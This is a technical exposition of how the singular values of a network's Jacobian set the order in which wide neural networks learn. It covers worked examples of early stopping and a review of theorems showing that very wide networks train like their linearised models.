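# Jacobian spectra and the order in which wide neural networks learn

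## The network Jacobian, and which components a linear model fits first

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the network's outputs match a set of targets. Many networks are over-parameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than output values to fit, and these networks can usually match any targets, even random ones. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, fits some patterns in the targets within a few steps but may need thousands of steps for others. If the meaningful patterns come early and the noise comes late, stopping training part-way produces a network that has learned the signal and little of the noise.

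When a model's output depends linearly on its parameters, linear algebra gives the exact order in which the model learns patterns. The model learns each pattern at a speed determined by a corresponding singular value of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its parameters. Very wide neural networks stay close to a linear model during training because each of their many parameters needs to move only slightly, so much of the theory about what a network learns first is based on the linear case.

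### Outputs, residual and Jacobian

Take a network with p parameters, written as one long vector θ, and n output values to fit. These values can be the network's predictions on n data points, or the n pixels of a single image that the network generates. A classifier that gives K numbers for each data point has nK output values, and Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, simply stack them into one list. Let f(θ) be the vector of all outputs and y the vector of targets. The residual r = y − f(θ) is the part of the target still missing from the output. Training tries to make the squared loss small:

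L(θ) = ½ ‖y − f(θ)‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared entries of the residual.

Gradient descent starts from some initial parameters θ_0 and repeatedly takes a small step downhill. The step is −η times the gradient of the loss, where the number η is the step size, or learning rate. By the chain rule that step equals

ηJ^T r,

where J is the Jacobian and J^T its transpose. J has one row for each output value and one column for each parameter, and its entry in row i and column j is the derivative ∂f_i/∂θ_j. Research on neural networks uses the word "Jacobian" for two other matrices as well, the derivative of the outputs with respect to the inputs and the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones, and J is neither of these.

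The singular value decomposition splits J into separate channels from parameters to outputs:

J = σ_1 w_1 v_1^T + σ_2 w_2 v_2^T + … + σ_n w_n v_n^T.

The v_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of parameters, and the w_i, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of outputs. In a linear model, moving the parameters a distance of one along v_i moves the output a distance of σ_i along w_i, where σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_n ≥ 0 are the singular values. Each w_i is a pattern across the data points or pixels, so if the network generates an image, w_i is an image too. In many calculated cases, the patterns with the largest singular values vary slowly from one pixel or input to the next. Because the w_i are n perpendicular vectors in an n-dimensional space, every target and every residual r is a sum of multiples of them. The multiple of w_i in r is ⟨w_i, r⟩, the component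 of r along w_i.

The n-by-n matrix JJ^T has the patterns w_i as its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues σ_i². Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j, so it measures how much a parameter step that raises one output also raises the other. JJ^T has been called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) since 2018.

### What one step does to the residual

Suppose now that the model is linear in its parameters:

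f(θ) = f(θ_0) + J(θ − θ_0),

with a J that never changes. Ordinary linear regression is the plainest case. There, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*, point out, the Jacobian is just the table of input data. The model may depend on its inputs in as complicated a way as one likes; only the dependence on the parameters has to be linear.

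A gradient step changes the parameters by ηJ^T r. The output therefore changes by J times that, or ηJJ^T r, and the residual loses the same amount:

r_(τ+1) = (I − ηJJ^T) r_τ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ counts the steps. Because the w_i are eigenvectors of JJ^T, the matrix I − ηJJ^T multiplies the component along w_i by 1 − ησ_i² and does nothing else to it. After τ steps,

r_τ = Σ_i (1 − ησ_i²)^τ ⟨w_i, r_0⟩ w_i.

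Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020) use this formula to introduce their theory of image-generating networks in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*. The formula is exact and has no cross terms, so how quickly the model fits one component does not depend on how large the others are.

The singular value enters squared because the error in pattern w_i is scaled by σ_i twice, first when J^T maps it to a parameter change and again when J maps that change back to the outputs. The error in a channel with a singular value ten times smaller therefore shrinks a hundred times more slowly.

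A component shrinks only if the factor 1 − ησ_i² lies between −1 and 1, which requires a step size η below 2/σ_i². The strongest channel sets the tightest limit, η < 2/σ_1². Above this limit, the component along w_1 grows at every step and training diverges. With η between 1/σ_1² and 2/σ_1², the leading component changes sign at each step while it decays. At or below 1/σ_1², the range that Heckel and Soltanolkotabi assume, every factor lies between 0 and 1 and the decay is smooth. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, studied a variant of gradient descent in which every update has a fixed length, so the effective step size grows as the gradient shrinks. In their model, this speeds up the fitting of the weak channels until the effective step size reaches 2/σ_1², where the strongest channel becomes unstable and the speed-up breaks down.

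When ησ_i² is small, (1 − ησ_i²)^τ is close to exp(−ησ_i²τ). Component i of the error therefore takes about 1/(ησ_i²) steps to shrink to 37% of its starting size, and about 4.6 times as many to shrink to 1%. A larger step size shortens all these times by the same factor. Since η can be at most 2/σ_1², a component with σ_i² a thousand times smaller than σ_1² needs at least about 500 steps to shrink to 37%.

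Suppose a model with three outputs has a Jacobian with squared singular values 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and call the corresponding components of the residual fast, middle and slow. With η = 0.5, each step multiplies the fast component by 0.5, the middle one by 0.95 and the slow one by 0.995. After 10 steps, 0.1% of the fast component remains, along with 60% of the middle one and 95% of the slow one. After 100 steps, the fast component is negligible and 0.6% of the middle one remains, but so does 61% of the slow one.

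Theorists often condense all this into one number, the smallest eigenvalue of JJ^T. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a worst-case training-speed parameter and shows that if every eigenvalue is at least some positive number, the whole residual shrinks exponentially at that rate or faster. This bound can be very loose. In the three-component model, it allows 61% of the residual to remain after 100 steps, which is accurate only for a target that lies wholly along the slow pattern. For a target along the fast pattern, 0.1% of the residual remains after ten steps. The order of learning depends on all the singular values and on how the target divides among the patterns.

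The slow components also require more movement in parameter space. To produce one unit of output along w_i, the parameters must move a distance of 1/σ_i along v_i. In the example, this distance is 1 for the fast pattern, 3.2 for the middle one and 10 for the slow one. Gradient descent on a linear model moves only along the v_i, so among all parameter settings that fit the target exactly, it ends at the one nearest to its start. That setting can still be far from the start if the target has large components along the w_i with small σ_i.

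### How many components the model has fitted

With thousands of outputs, counting components makes more sense than following each one. A component is mostly fitted once ητσ_i² is well above 1 and barely fitted while ητσ_i² is well below 1. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a theoretical study of how the loss falls when the kernel stays frozen, puts the boundary at the same point, an eigenvalue of 1/T at time T = ητ. Components with much larger eigenvalues are finished by then, and those with much smaller eigenvalues have barely begun.

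The count then depends on spectral decay, which is how quickly the singular values fall from the largest to the smallest. Suppose the squared singular values follow a power law, σ_i² = i^(−a). The condition ητ i^(−a) ≥ 1 holds for all i up to (ητ)^(1/a), so the model has fitted about (ητ)^(1/a) components after τ steps. Lavie and colleagues derive this count for their model. With a = 2, the model has fitted about 10 components at a training time ητ of 100 and about 100 components at 10,000. If the decay is exponential instead, say σ_i² = e^(−i), the condition becomes i ≤ log(ητ), and the model has fitted about 5 and about 9 components at the same two training times.

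The same argument gives the loss. If the squared components of the target fall off as i^(−s), with s greater than 1, the remaining loss is the sum over the components not yet fitted, which shrinks in proportion to (ητ)^(−(s−1)/a). Each component decays exponentially, but the total loss follows a power law because slower components always remain. According to *From Spectra to Joint Schedules*, this result depends on how much of the target's weight lies at eigenvalues near zero, and does not require the individual eigenvalues and target coefficients to follow exact power laws.

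Random noise that is independent from one output to the next has, on average, equally large components along every w_i, because its variance is the same in every direction. With 10,000 outputs, σ_i² = i^(−2), and a signal whose squared components also fall as i^(−2), the model at training time ητ = 10,000 has fitted all but about 0.4% of the signal's energy (the sum of its squared components), but only about 1% of the noise's. The training procedure does not distinguish signal from noise, so this difference comes entirely from where each lies relative to the patterns of J.

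Each component is fitted gradually, which limits how cleanly any stopping time can separate two groups of components. A component is 99% fitted when ητσ_i² reaches about 4.6, and less than 1% fitted while ητσ_i² is under about 0.01. For one group to be 99% fitted while another is still less than 1% fitted, their squared singular values must differ by a factor of about 460, and so their singular values by a factor of about 21. If the spectrum falls more gently, many components are partly fitted at any moment. If all the singular values are equal, all components are fitted at the same rate, and stopping early shrinks the whole fit towards its starting point.

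### Early stopping as a trade between bias and variance

Ending training before the network has fitted the noise in its target is called early stopping. The residual formula turns its effect into arithmetic. Let the target be y = x + z, where x is the clean signal and z is noise with variance s² in every component, and let the output start at zero. Write q_i = 1 − ησ_i². After τ steps the output's component along w_i is (1 − q_i^τ)(x_i + z_i). Subtract the clean value x_i, square, and average over the noise, and the expected squared error is

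Σ_i [ q_i^(2τ) x_i² + (1 − q_i^τ)² s² ].

The term with x_i² is the squared bias, the error from signal the model has not yet fitted, and it falls with training. The term with s² is the variance, the error from noise the model has fitted, and it rises from zero to s² for every component.

Give the three-component model a signal of 1 along the fast pattern, 0.3 along the middle one and 0 along the slow one, and noise of variance 0.04 in each. Working the formula through gives these values (rounded, so that the last column may differ in its final digit from the sum of the two before it):

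| Steps | Error from unfitted signal | Error from fitted noise | Total expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.090 | 0 | 1.090 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.079 |
| 22 | 0.009 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The error is lowest at step 22 and stays below 0.07 from step 17 to step 31, so the exact stopping step is not critical. By step 22 the model has recovered nearly all of the large, fast part of the signal and about two thirds of the middle part. It has fit very little noise from the slow pattern, which contains no signal. Training to the end fits the target perfectly but leaves nearly twice the error.

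The components have different best stopping times. Setting the derivative of each term to zero shows that the error is smallest when a fraction s²/(x_i² + s²) of component i is left unfitted. The model reaches that point around step 5 for the fast component and at step 23 for the middle one. The slow component has no signal, so it is best not fitted at all. If each component could stop at its own best time, the total error would be 0.066. A single stopping time comes within 0.002 of that because the strong parts of the signal happen to lie along the strong channels.

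Early stopping barely helps if the signal is reversed, with 0 along the fast pattern, 0.3 along the middle one and 1 along the slow one. The model then has to train for about 650 steps to recover the large component, and by that point it has fitted essentially all the noise in the other two. The lowest error on the whole path is 0.118, compared with 0.120 in the limit. Early stopping helps to the extent that the signal lies along patterns with large singular values, which depends on both the model and the data. Spectral decay alone, however fast, does not guarantee a benefit.

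Heckel and Soltanolkotabi prove a general bound for the favourable case. They assume that the signal lies within the first p patterns and that the noise has total energy ς², spread evenly over n components. If σ_p is sufficiently larger than σ_(p+1), there is a stopping time at which the model has fitted nearly all the signal and the squared error is of order ς²p/n, because only the noise in the first p patterns remains. They illustrate this numerically with a 100-by-100 matrix J with decaying singular values and a target equal to the leading pattern plus noise. The model recovers the leading component long before it fits the rest.

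The idea is much older than the neural tangent kernel. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces it to Strand's 1974 work on recovering signals from indirect measurements and to Morgan and Bourlard's 1989 finding that early stopping helps neural networks. The paper compares early stopping with ridge regression, a standard method that trains to the end but adds a penalty of strength λ on large parameters. Ridge regression keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of each component, while gradient descent with very small steps keeps 1 − exp(−tσ²) at training time t. Both hold back weak components more than strong ones. Ali and colleagues proved that if λ = 1/t, the error of early-stopped gradient descent is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression, at any training time and for any data matrix. The three-component model is consistent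 with this bound, since at step 22 gradient descent has an error of 0.068 and the matching ridge fit has 0.072. Early stopping is therefore a form of regularisation, meaning that it limits how closely the model follows its data, even though the loss contains no penalty.

Their formulas also show that noise in component i adds at most s² to the squared error of the fitted outputs but up to s²/σ_i² to the squared error of the parameters, because the parameters must move far to reproduce noise in a component with small σ_i. In the three-component model, the squared parameter error due to noise approaches 4.44 as training continues, and 4 of that comes from the slow pattern. At step 22 the squared parameter error, including the unfitted signal, is about 0.36. Predictions on inputs outside the training data depend on the parameters, so noise that barely affects the fitted outputs can still make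 these predictions worse.

Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, solved a larger model with this mechanism. A linear model learns from noisy examples of a single hidden direction. The input data have two singular values, 1 and a smaller one, so the model learns some directions of the data quickly and others slowly. They ask whether an eigenvalue belonging to the hidden direction stands out from the eigenvalues that noise produces in the symmetrized weight matrix (the matrix plus its transpose). When the smaller singular value is 0.1, the speeds differ by a factor of 100, and a signal of intermediate strength stands out only for a limited time. It emerges as the model learns the fast directions, then disappears once the slow directions add enough amplified noise. When the two singular values are equal, a signal that emerges stays visible.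 They conjecture that a signal is either never visible, visible for good once it emerges, or visible only for a while, and they support this with calculations and simulations. In further simulations, the temporary window also appeared with a power-law spectrum and in nonlinear networks.

Since the best stopping time depends on the unknown signal, users usually find it by monitoring the error on held-back data. Yao and colleagues derive a rule that needs no held-back data. For each component, they multiply the starting residual by the current residual, and they stop training when these products no longer correlate with the eigenvalues across components. Before that time, the strong channels still hold more than their share of the residual, a sign that the model has structure left to learn. Afterward, the residual is mostly in the weak channels, and further training would mainly fit noise.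 In their simulations and in an application to protein measurements from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, stopping by this rule gave predictions about as accurate as stopping on held-back data. They also define an effective number of fitted parameters, the sum over all components of the fraction fitted so far. For the three-component model, this number is 1.4 at step 10, 1.8 at step 22, 2.4 at step 100 and 3 in the limit, while the model's nominal size stays the same.

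*The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) applies the same decomposition to real data, breaking a neural-network fit of the proton's internal structure into the components of its tangent kernel. Noise affects both the central result and its uncertainty most through the directions that the scattering data constrain poorly. The paper describes early stopping as choosing a point between bias and variance.

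### Information and nuisance spaces

Oymak and colleagues divide the left singular vectors into two groups using a cut-off α. They call the span of those with singular values above α the information space, and the span of the rest the nuisance space. The sizes of a target's parts in the two spaces, together with α, summarise how hard the target is to learn. The cut-off also sets a natural length of training. After Γ/(ηα²) steps, where the user chooses Γ, each component of a linear model's residual in the information space has shrunk to at most e^(−Γ) of its original size, which is below 1% for Γ = 5.

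They introduce the distinction with a linear regression on n = 200 data points with d = 500 input features each, so the model has more parameters than data points. The clean input matrix has rank 5, so all 200 rows are linear combinations of five of them, and its five nonzero singular values equal 1. They add Gaussian noise of variance 0.2²/200 to every entry and Gaussian noise of variance 2²/200 to every label. The goal is to predict well on the clean data despite both kinds of noise.

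During gradient descent, the test error dropped quickly over the first few iterations and then rose slowly. It dipped because the part of the error within the five-dimensional space of the clean data fell fast, while the part in the other 195 dimensions rose slowly. In this example, the information space is the column space of the clean data. The leading left singular vectors of the noisy table span approximately the same space, which is why a cut-off on singular values finds it.

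Their settings allow a rough estimate of how far apart the two groups are. By the standard formulas of random matrix theory, the noise alone produces singular values between about 0.12 and 0.52, and the five signal directions, with the noise added, have singular values near 1.07. The squared singular values, which set the speed of fitting, are about 1.14 for the signal directions and at most 0.27 for the noise. Gradient descent therefore fits the information space roughly four times as fast as the fastest nuisance direction and about 85 times as fast as the slowest. This is far below the 460-fold gap that a clean separation needs, so the model fits some label noise from the beginning. However, the five signal directions hold only 5/200, or 2.5%, of the label noise. The other 97.5% lies in the nuisance space and enters the fit gradually.

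The slow rise also has a definite cause. On fresh draws of the noise, the expected error in the nuisance space equals

½(1 − 5/200)(0.2²‖w‖² + 2²),

where w is here the vector of weights. The label noise in this expression is constant, and the only thing that training can change is the length of w. Fitting a piece of label noise through a weak channel lengthens w by much more than fitting the same amount through a strong one, and each addition makes the model more sensitive to noise in its inputs.

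When the spectrum has a visible gap, as in this constructed example, any cut-off α inside the gap gives the same two spaces. When the singular values fall smoothly, the spaces depend on α, so a statement such as "most of the label lies in the information space" is meaningful only if α is given.

### When the Jacobian itself changes

The analysis above assumes that J stays fixed, but a neural network's Jacobian depends on its parameters, which change during training. For example, a model with two parameters a and b and the single output ab has the Jacobian (b, a), so its kernel is JJ^T = a² + b². If training starts at a = b = 0.1 with target 1 and η = 0.1, the kernel is initially 0.02, and the linear formula predicts that the residual will take about 500 steps to fall to 37% of its initial size. Gradient descent on the actual model takes only 27 steps, because the kernel grows as both parameters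 increase, reaching 2 at the end of training.

If the output is instead ab − 100 and training starts at a = b = 10, again with the target 1, the output again starts near zero. But each parameter has to move only from 10 to about 10.05, and the kernel goes from 200 to 202, so the linear formula is nearly exact. The two cases differ in how far the parameters must move relative to the distance over which J changes.

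When any network is trained on the squared loss with very small steps, its residual r changes at the rate −JJ^T r, where J is the network's current Jacobian. Yao and colleagues show that if the kernels JJ^T at different times all share the same eigenvectors, each component of the residual still decays on its own, at a rate set by its average eigenvalue over the training so far. They also show that if the eigenvectors rotate as well, the components mix, and the initial spectrum no longer determines the order of fitting.

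Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives the frozen-kernel solution for infinitely wide networks, but objects that the hidden layers in that limit stay close to their random starting state, so the network does not adapt its internal representation to the task. "This cannot be the crux of deep learning," he writes. Theories of finite networks therefore need a correction. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025), which applies the step-by-step recursion to networks that represent images and other signals, writes the difference between the finite network and its frozen-kernel counterpart as a separate term. The formula for the residual does not bound this term. Bounding it requires a proof for the particular kind of network or measurements of the network's Jacobian during training.

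## Proofs that a very wide network trains like its linearised model

The residual formula holds approximately for a very wide network, because J changes very little while the network trains. Training in which J hardly changes is called the kernel regime or lazy training. Since 2018 theorists have proved bounds on the gap between a network and its linearised model, the first-order expansion of the network in its parameters around their starting values.

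### Why J barely changes in a wide network

Take a network with one input x, one output and k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j a_j φ(w_j x).

The hidden weights w_j start at random values of order one. The output weights a_j are fixed, each +1 or −1 at random, and φ is the smooth, nonlinear activation function that every hidden unit applies to its input. The derivative of f with respect to w_j is a_j φ'(w_j x) x/√k. There are k of these derivatives, each of size about 1/√k, so the row of J that they form has a length of order one, however large k is.

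Suppose training has to change the output by one. Since J has length of order one, the vector of hidden weights has to move a distance of order one, and a single weight moves only about 1/√k. That movement changes the output by about 1/√k × 1/√k = 1/k, and k such changes with the same sign add up to one. The derivative with respect to w_j also changes, by (1/√k) φ'' times the movement, which is again about 1/k. But these k changes are separate entries of J, so the change in J has length of only about √k × 1/k = 1/√k.

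Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, do this calculation for output weights drawn from a normal distribution and get √(log k)/√k instead of 1/√k. Each hidden weight appears in only one term of the sum, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal and its norm is its largest entry in absolute value. The extra √(log k) comes from the largest of the k output weights, which grows slowly with k.

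One version of the network has an exact solution. Replace φ by the identity, set x = 1 and train the output weights as well, so that f = (1/√k) Σ_j a_j w_j. With k = 1 this is the two-parameter model ab. The kernel JJ^T is a single number, Σ_j (a_j² + w_j²)/k. If the steps are very small, f changes at the rate JJ^T r and the kernel changes at the rate 4rf/k. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating gives

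JJ^T = 2√(1 + f²/k)

for a network that starts with f = 0 and a kernel of 2, which is roughly what random weights of variance one produce when k is large.

| Width k | Growth of the kernel as the output goes from 0 to 1 | Growth as the output goes from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 410% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

J changes by more than the kernel does. As the output goes from 0 to 1, J changes by about 5% of its length at k = 100 and by 0.5% at k = 10,000, in proportion to 1/√k. In this model the change is at right angles to J, so it hardly alters JJ^T.

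### The scale of the output

According to the formula, the kernel's growth depends on f²/k, so making the target ten times larger cancels the effect of making the network a hundred times wider. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed more generally that essentially any parametric model can train lazily when its output is multiplied by an explicit scale factor, provided the output is close to zero at the start.

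Multiplying the output by a number c multiplies both J and its rate of change by c, but the parameters need to move only 1/c as far to reach the same target. The relative change in J therefore falls by a factor of c. In the exact model, a network with 4 hidden units and c = 50 has a kernel that grows by 0.005% on the way to a target of 1, the same as a network with 10,000 hidden units and c = 1. The starting output has to be near zero because c multiplies that too. Using c = 50 also makes the kernel c² = 2,500 times larger, so the largest stable step size is 2,500 times smaller.

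A large scale can also come from how the weights are initialised or parameterised. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach trained a two-layer network with ReLU activations, max(0, t), from normal random weights, and found lazy training when the variance of the weights was large. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, compares two parameterisations of a network with one hidden layer of width k. In the standard version, the output weights have variance 1/k and there is no factor in front of the sum. In the other, the weights have variance one and the sum is multiplied by 1/√k. Both give the same distribution of functions before training, but in the standard version the derivative with respect to each output weight is of order one, so the kernel grows in proportion to the width and the largest stable step size shrinks. Most theorems on constant kernels use the second version, known as the NTK parameterisation.

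### The first theorems

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel JJ^T at random starting weights converges to an explicit, non-random limit and then stays constant during training. The first result is a law of large numbers. In a one-hidden-layer network, each entry of JJ^T is an average over many independent hidden units, so it hardly varies from one random start to the next. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) separates the two results and calls the second surprising. For least-squares regression, Jacot and colleagues concluded that the infinitely wide network converges fastest along the largest principal components of the kernel, and offered this as a theoretical reason for early stopping.

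Their theorem takes the layers to infinite width one after another and covers only a finite training time. Later work removed or loosened both restrictions. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) credits Arora and colleagues with extending the theorem to unlimited training time for the squared loss. Also in 2019, Lee and colleagues proved that in the kernel regime gradient descent on the network converges to gradient descent on the linearised model.

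Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) traced the constancy to the second derivatives. In Plenk and colleagues' restatement of their result, a sufficiently wide network has a Jacobian of bounded size within any fixed distance of the starting weights, and the Jacobian changes by at most a constant times (log k)^c/√k per unit of distance, where c depends only on the architecture. The result covers fully connected networks, residual networks (which add a layer's input to its output) and convolutional networks with many channels, as long as the last layer is linear. Convolutional networks therefore also reach the kernel regime in the limit of many channels. The result does not give the number of channels a particular network needs, which would require a bound with explicit constants.

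### A closeness theorem with explicit constants

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi prove a bound of this kind in an appendix, for any nonlinear model trained on the squared loss by gradient descent with a constant step size. They compare the network with a linear model built on a fixed matrix J_ref, the reference Jacobian, which only has to be close to the network's own Jacobian at the start of training. The network's Jacobian is random, but they can choose a J_ref whose singular vectors they know exactly.

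They make three assumptions, in which the norm of a matrix means its largest singular value:

- The singular values of J_ref lie between a positive smallest value σ_n and an upper bound β, and the norm of the network's Jacobian J(θ) never exceeds β for any parameters θ.
- At the start, J(θ_0) differs from J_ref by at most ε_0 in norm.
- Anywhere within a radius R of θ_0, J(θ) differs from J(θ_0) by at most ε/2.

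The radius is

R = 2‖J_ref^† r_0‖ + (2/σ_n²)(ε_0 + ε)(1 + 2ηTβ²)‖r_0‖,

where r_0 is the starting residual, T is the number of steps and J_ref^† is the pseudo-inverse of J_ref. The quantity ‖J_ref^† r_0‖ is the distance that the linear model's parameters travel to fit the target exactly. The second term allows for the network drifting away from the linear model over T steps. With a step size η of at most 1/β² and no more than 1/(2ηε²) steps, the conclusion is that the network's residual r_τ and the linear model's residual r̃_τ satisfy

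‖r_τ − r̃_τ‖ ≤ 2(β/σ_n²)(ε_0 + ε)‖r_0‖

at every step τ up to T.

The proof uses induction over the training steps to avoid a circular argument. J stays nearly constant only near the starting point, and the parameters stay there only if training roughly follows the linear model, which requires J to be nearly constant. Suppose that up to some step the two residuals are close and the parameters have moved at most R/2. The next gradient step has length at most R/2, so the parameters are still within R of the starting point, where the third assumption controls J.

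The next part of the induction bounds the new gap between the residuals. If e_τ is the gap after τ steps, then

‖e_(τ+1)‖ ≤ ηβ(ε_0 + ε)‖r̃_τ‖ + (1 + ηε²)‖e_τ‖.

The first term is new error from using a slightly wrong Jacobian. It is proportional to the linear model's remaining residual, which is multiplied by at most 1 − ησ_n² at each step, so these errors sum to at most (β/σ_n²)(ε_0 + ε)‖r_0‖ over training. The second term is the possible growth of existing error. Limiting the number of steps to 1/(2ηε²) keeps that growth from more than doubling the total, which accounts for the factor of 2 in the theorem. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi then add up the differences between the two sequences of gradients to show that the two parameter vectors are also close. Since the linear model's parameters never move further than ‖J_ref^† r_0‖ from the start, the network's parameters are within R/2 of the start,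 and the induction continues to the next step.

For the three-component model, σ_n is 0.1 and β can be 1, so the bound on the gap is 200(ε_0 + ε)‖r_0‖. This guarantees a gap of at most 1% of ‖r_0‖ only if ε_0 + ε is at most 0.00005. The network's Jacobian can then change by only about one part in 20,000 of its largest singular value.

### How much width the theorem needs

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi apply the theorem to a convolutional generator with k channels, one hidden layer, ReLU activations, a fixed filter and fixed output weights of size 1/√k. The second assumption holds with ε_0 proportional to k^(−1/4). The third takes more work, because the derivative of ReLU is a step from 0 to 1. The Jacobian changes only where a channel switches on or off at some pixel, so they count how many channels can switch when the weights move a given distance. If the weights start with standard deviation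 ω and move at most R, the change in J relative to β is at most

2(R/ω)^(1/3) k^(−1/6).

This falls as k^(−1/6), much more slowly than the 1/√k of a smooth activation. For a fixed R/ω, a tenfold reduction takes a million times the width, compared with a hundred times for a smooth activation.

Let ξ be the gap they are willing to tolerate, as a fraction of the target's norm. The number of channels must then be at least of order

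n ξ^(−8) (β/σ_n)^18,

times a factor that depends on the length of training. The eighteenth power builds up in stages. To keep the final gap below ξ, the relative change in J must stay below about (ξ/8)(σ_n/β)². The cube root in the ReLU bound turns this tolerance into a sixth power of β/σ_n in √k. The distance R/ω contributes three more powers, one because weak components need long movements and two because the proof uses small starting weights to keep the initial output small. That makes nine powers in √k and eighteen in k.

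The width required by Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's main denoising theorem grows with the eighteenth power of β/σ_n, which is easy to miss because it sits inside a constant that depends only on the filter. This factor is 10^18 for the three-component model, where β/σ_n = 10, and about 6 × 10^23 for the 21-fold gap between singular values that a clean separation needs. The largest generator in their denoising comparison, a deeper network than the one in the theorem, has 512 channels. The fast spectral decay that makes early stopping useful also makes the required width this large.

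The bound on the gap depends on the smallest singular value σ_n because the proof adds up errors until the slowest component has died away. Stopping training earlier avoids this dependence. The linear residual never grows, so the new errors over T steps also sum to at most ηTβ(ε_0 + ε)‖r_0‖. If T is of order 1/(ησ_p²), where σ_p is the smallest singular value among the patterns that carry signal, then σ_p replaces σ_n in the bound. The linear model also travels at most √(ηT)‖r_0‖ in T steps, however small σ_n is.

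### Closeness on the information space only

Oymak and colleagues base their theory on this kind of saving. They require a close fit only on the information space for a chosen cut-off α, and they count the part of the target in the nuisance space as error. Their network has one hidden layer of k units, K outputs (one per class), smooth activations whose first two derivatives are bounded by B, and fixed random output weights. The n inputs have norm one and form the rows of a matrix X, and the stacked label vector y has norm √n. J now denotes the square root of the expected kernel at initialisation, up to a constant factor.

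After a number of steps proportional to Γ/(ηα²), with Γ chosen by the user, they bound the probability of misclassifying a new input by the sum of a bias term,

2‖Π_N y‖/√n,

a variance term,

(12B√K/√n) ( ‖J_I^† y‖ + (Γ/α)‖Π_N y‖ ),

and three smaller terms. Π_N y is the part of the labels in the nuisance space, and J_I is J restricted to the information space.

The bias term is twice the fraction of the label vector's length that lies in the nuisance space. Because the bound is on a probability, it can be informative only if that fraction is below one half, or equivalently if less than a quarter of the vector's squared length lies there. The variance term is proportional to the distance the weights travel. Its first part, ‖J_I^† y‖, is the distance needed to fit the labels on the information space, which is short when the labels lie along the strongest patterns. Its second part covers movement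 along weak patterns during the same steps. The three smaller terms are a tolerance of about 12ζ, where ζ is a precision the user sets; a sampling error of 5√(log(2/δ)/n), for a bound that holds with probability about 1 − δ; and 2e^(−Γ), for what remains unfitted on the information space.

The width has to be at least of order

Γ⁴ log n/(ζ⁴ ᾱ⁸),

where ᾱ is the cut-off α after division by a factor that depends on the size of the data. The smallest singular value has gone from the condition. If a few singular values are large and ᾱ can stay constant as the data set grows, the width needs to grow only like log n. A wider network permits a lower cut-off and hence a smaller bias, so in this theory width buys finer detail.

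The constants in front of log n are still large. Since the inputs have length one, ᾱ cannot exceed 1. To reduce 12ζ to 0.1, ζ must be about 0.008, and with Γ = 5 the factor multiplying log n is then at least 1.5 × 10^11. The variance term also shrinks slowly. Oymak and colleagues bound it by 36Γ/(ᾱ (n‖X‖²)^(1/4)). With the most favourable values, ᾱ = 1 and ‖X‖ = √n, this bound is 180/√n, which reaches 0.1 only at about 3.2 million training examples. The theorem therefore establishes how the error and the width scale with the data, but does not predict the error of a particular network.

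Oymak and colleagues contrast their condition with the earlier one of Arora and colleagues (2019), which they read as requiring a width of order n^8/λ^6, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. Setting their own cut-off at the bottom of the spectrum makes the information space the whole space, removes the bias and gives the same type of result. The required width for a single output is then of order n²‖X‖⁴ log n/λ⁴. Ignoring constants, with n = 1,000 and λ = 0.1 the earlier condition gives 10^30 and theirs gives at most about 7 × 10^16. If two training inputs coincide, λ is zero and both conditions require infinite width, but their condition with a higher cut-off is unaffected.

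The cut-off helps, for example, when the data are clustered. Suppose there are K classes with C clusters each, and every input sits almost exactly at its cluster's centre. There are then effectively only KC distinct inputs, so the kernel has effective rank at most K²C however many examples there are, and the labels lie entirely in the information space. Oymak and colleagues prove good classification once n exceeds about K²C, with a width of order K⁸C⁴ that does not depend on n. For ten classes with one cluster each, K⁸C⁴ is 10^8.

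A second theorem allows any initial weights, including those of a network already trained on another task, and defines the information space from the actual Jacobian at those weights. One can therefore apply it part-way through training, after J has changed, with the current residual in place of the labels. If J has adapted so that more of the residual lies along its strong patterns, the bound improves. Oymak and colleagues saw such adaptation in their experiments but did not prove that it happens. The theorem still treats J as nearly constant after the point where it is applied.

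### Classification losses

All the closeness results so far use the squared loss. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after a softmax function converts its outputs into probabilities. If each label puts probability one on a single class, this loss approaches its minimum only as the outputs go to infinity, and the parameters then leave every fixed neighbourhood of their starting point. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) showed that the kernel itself can diverge in this case, whatever its behaviour early in training.

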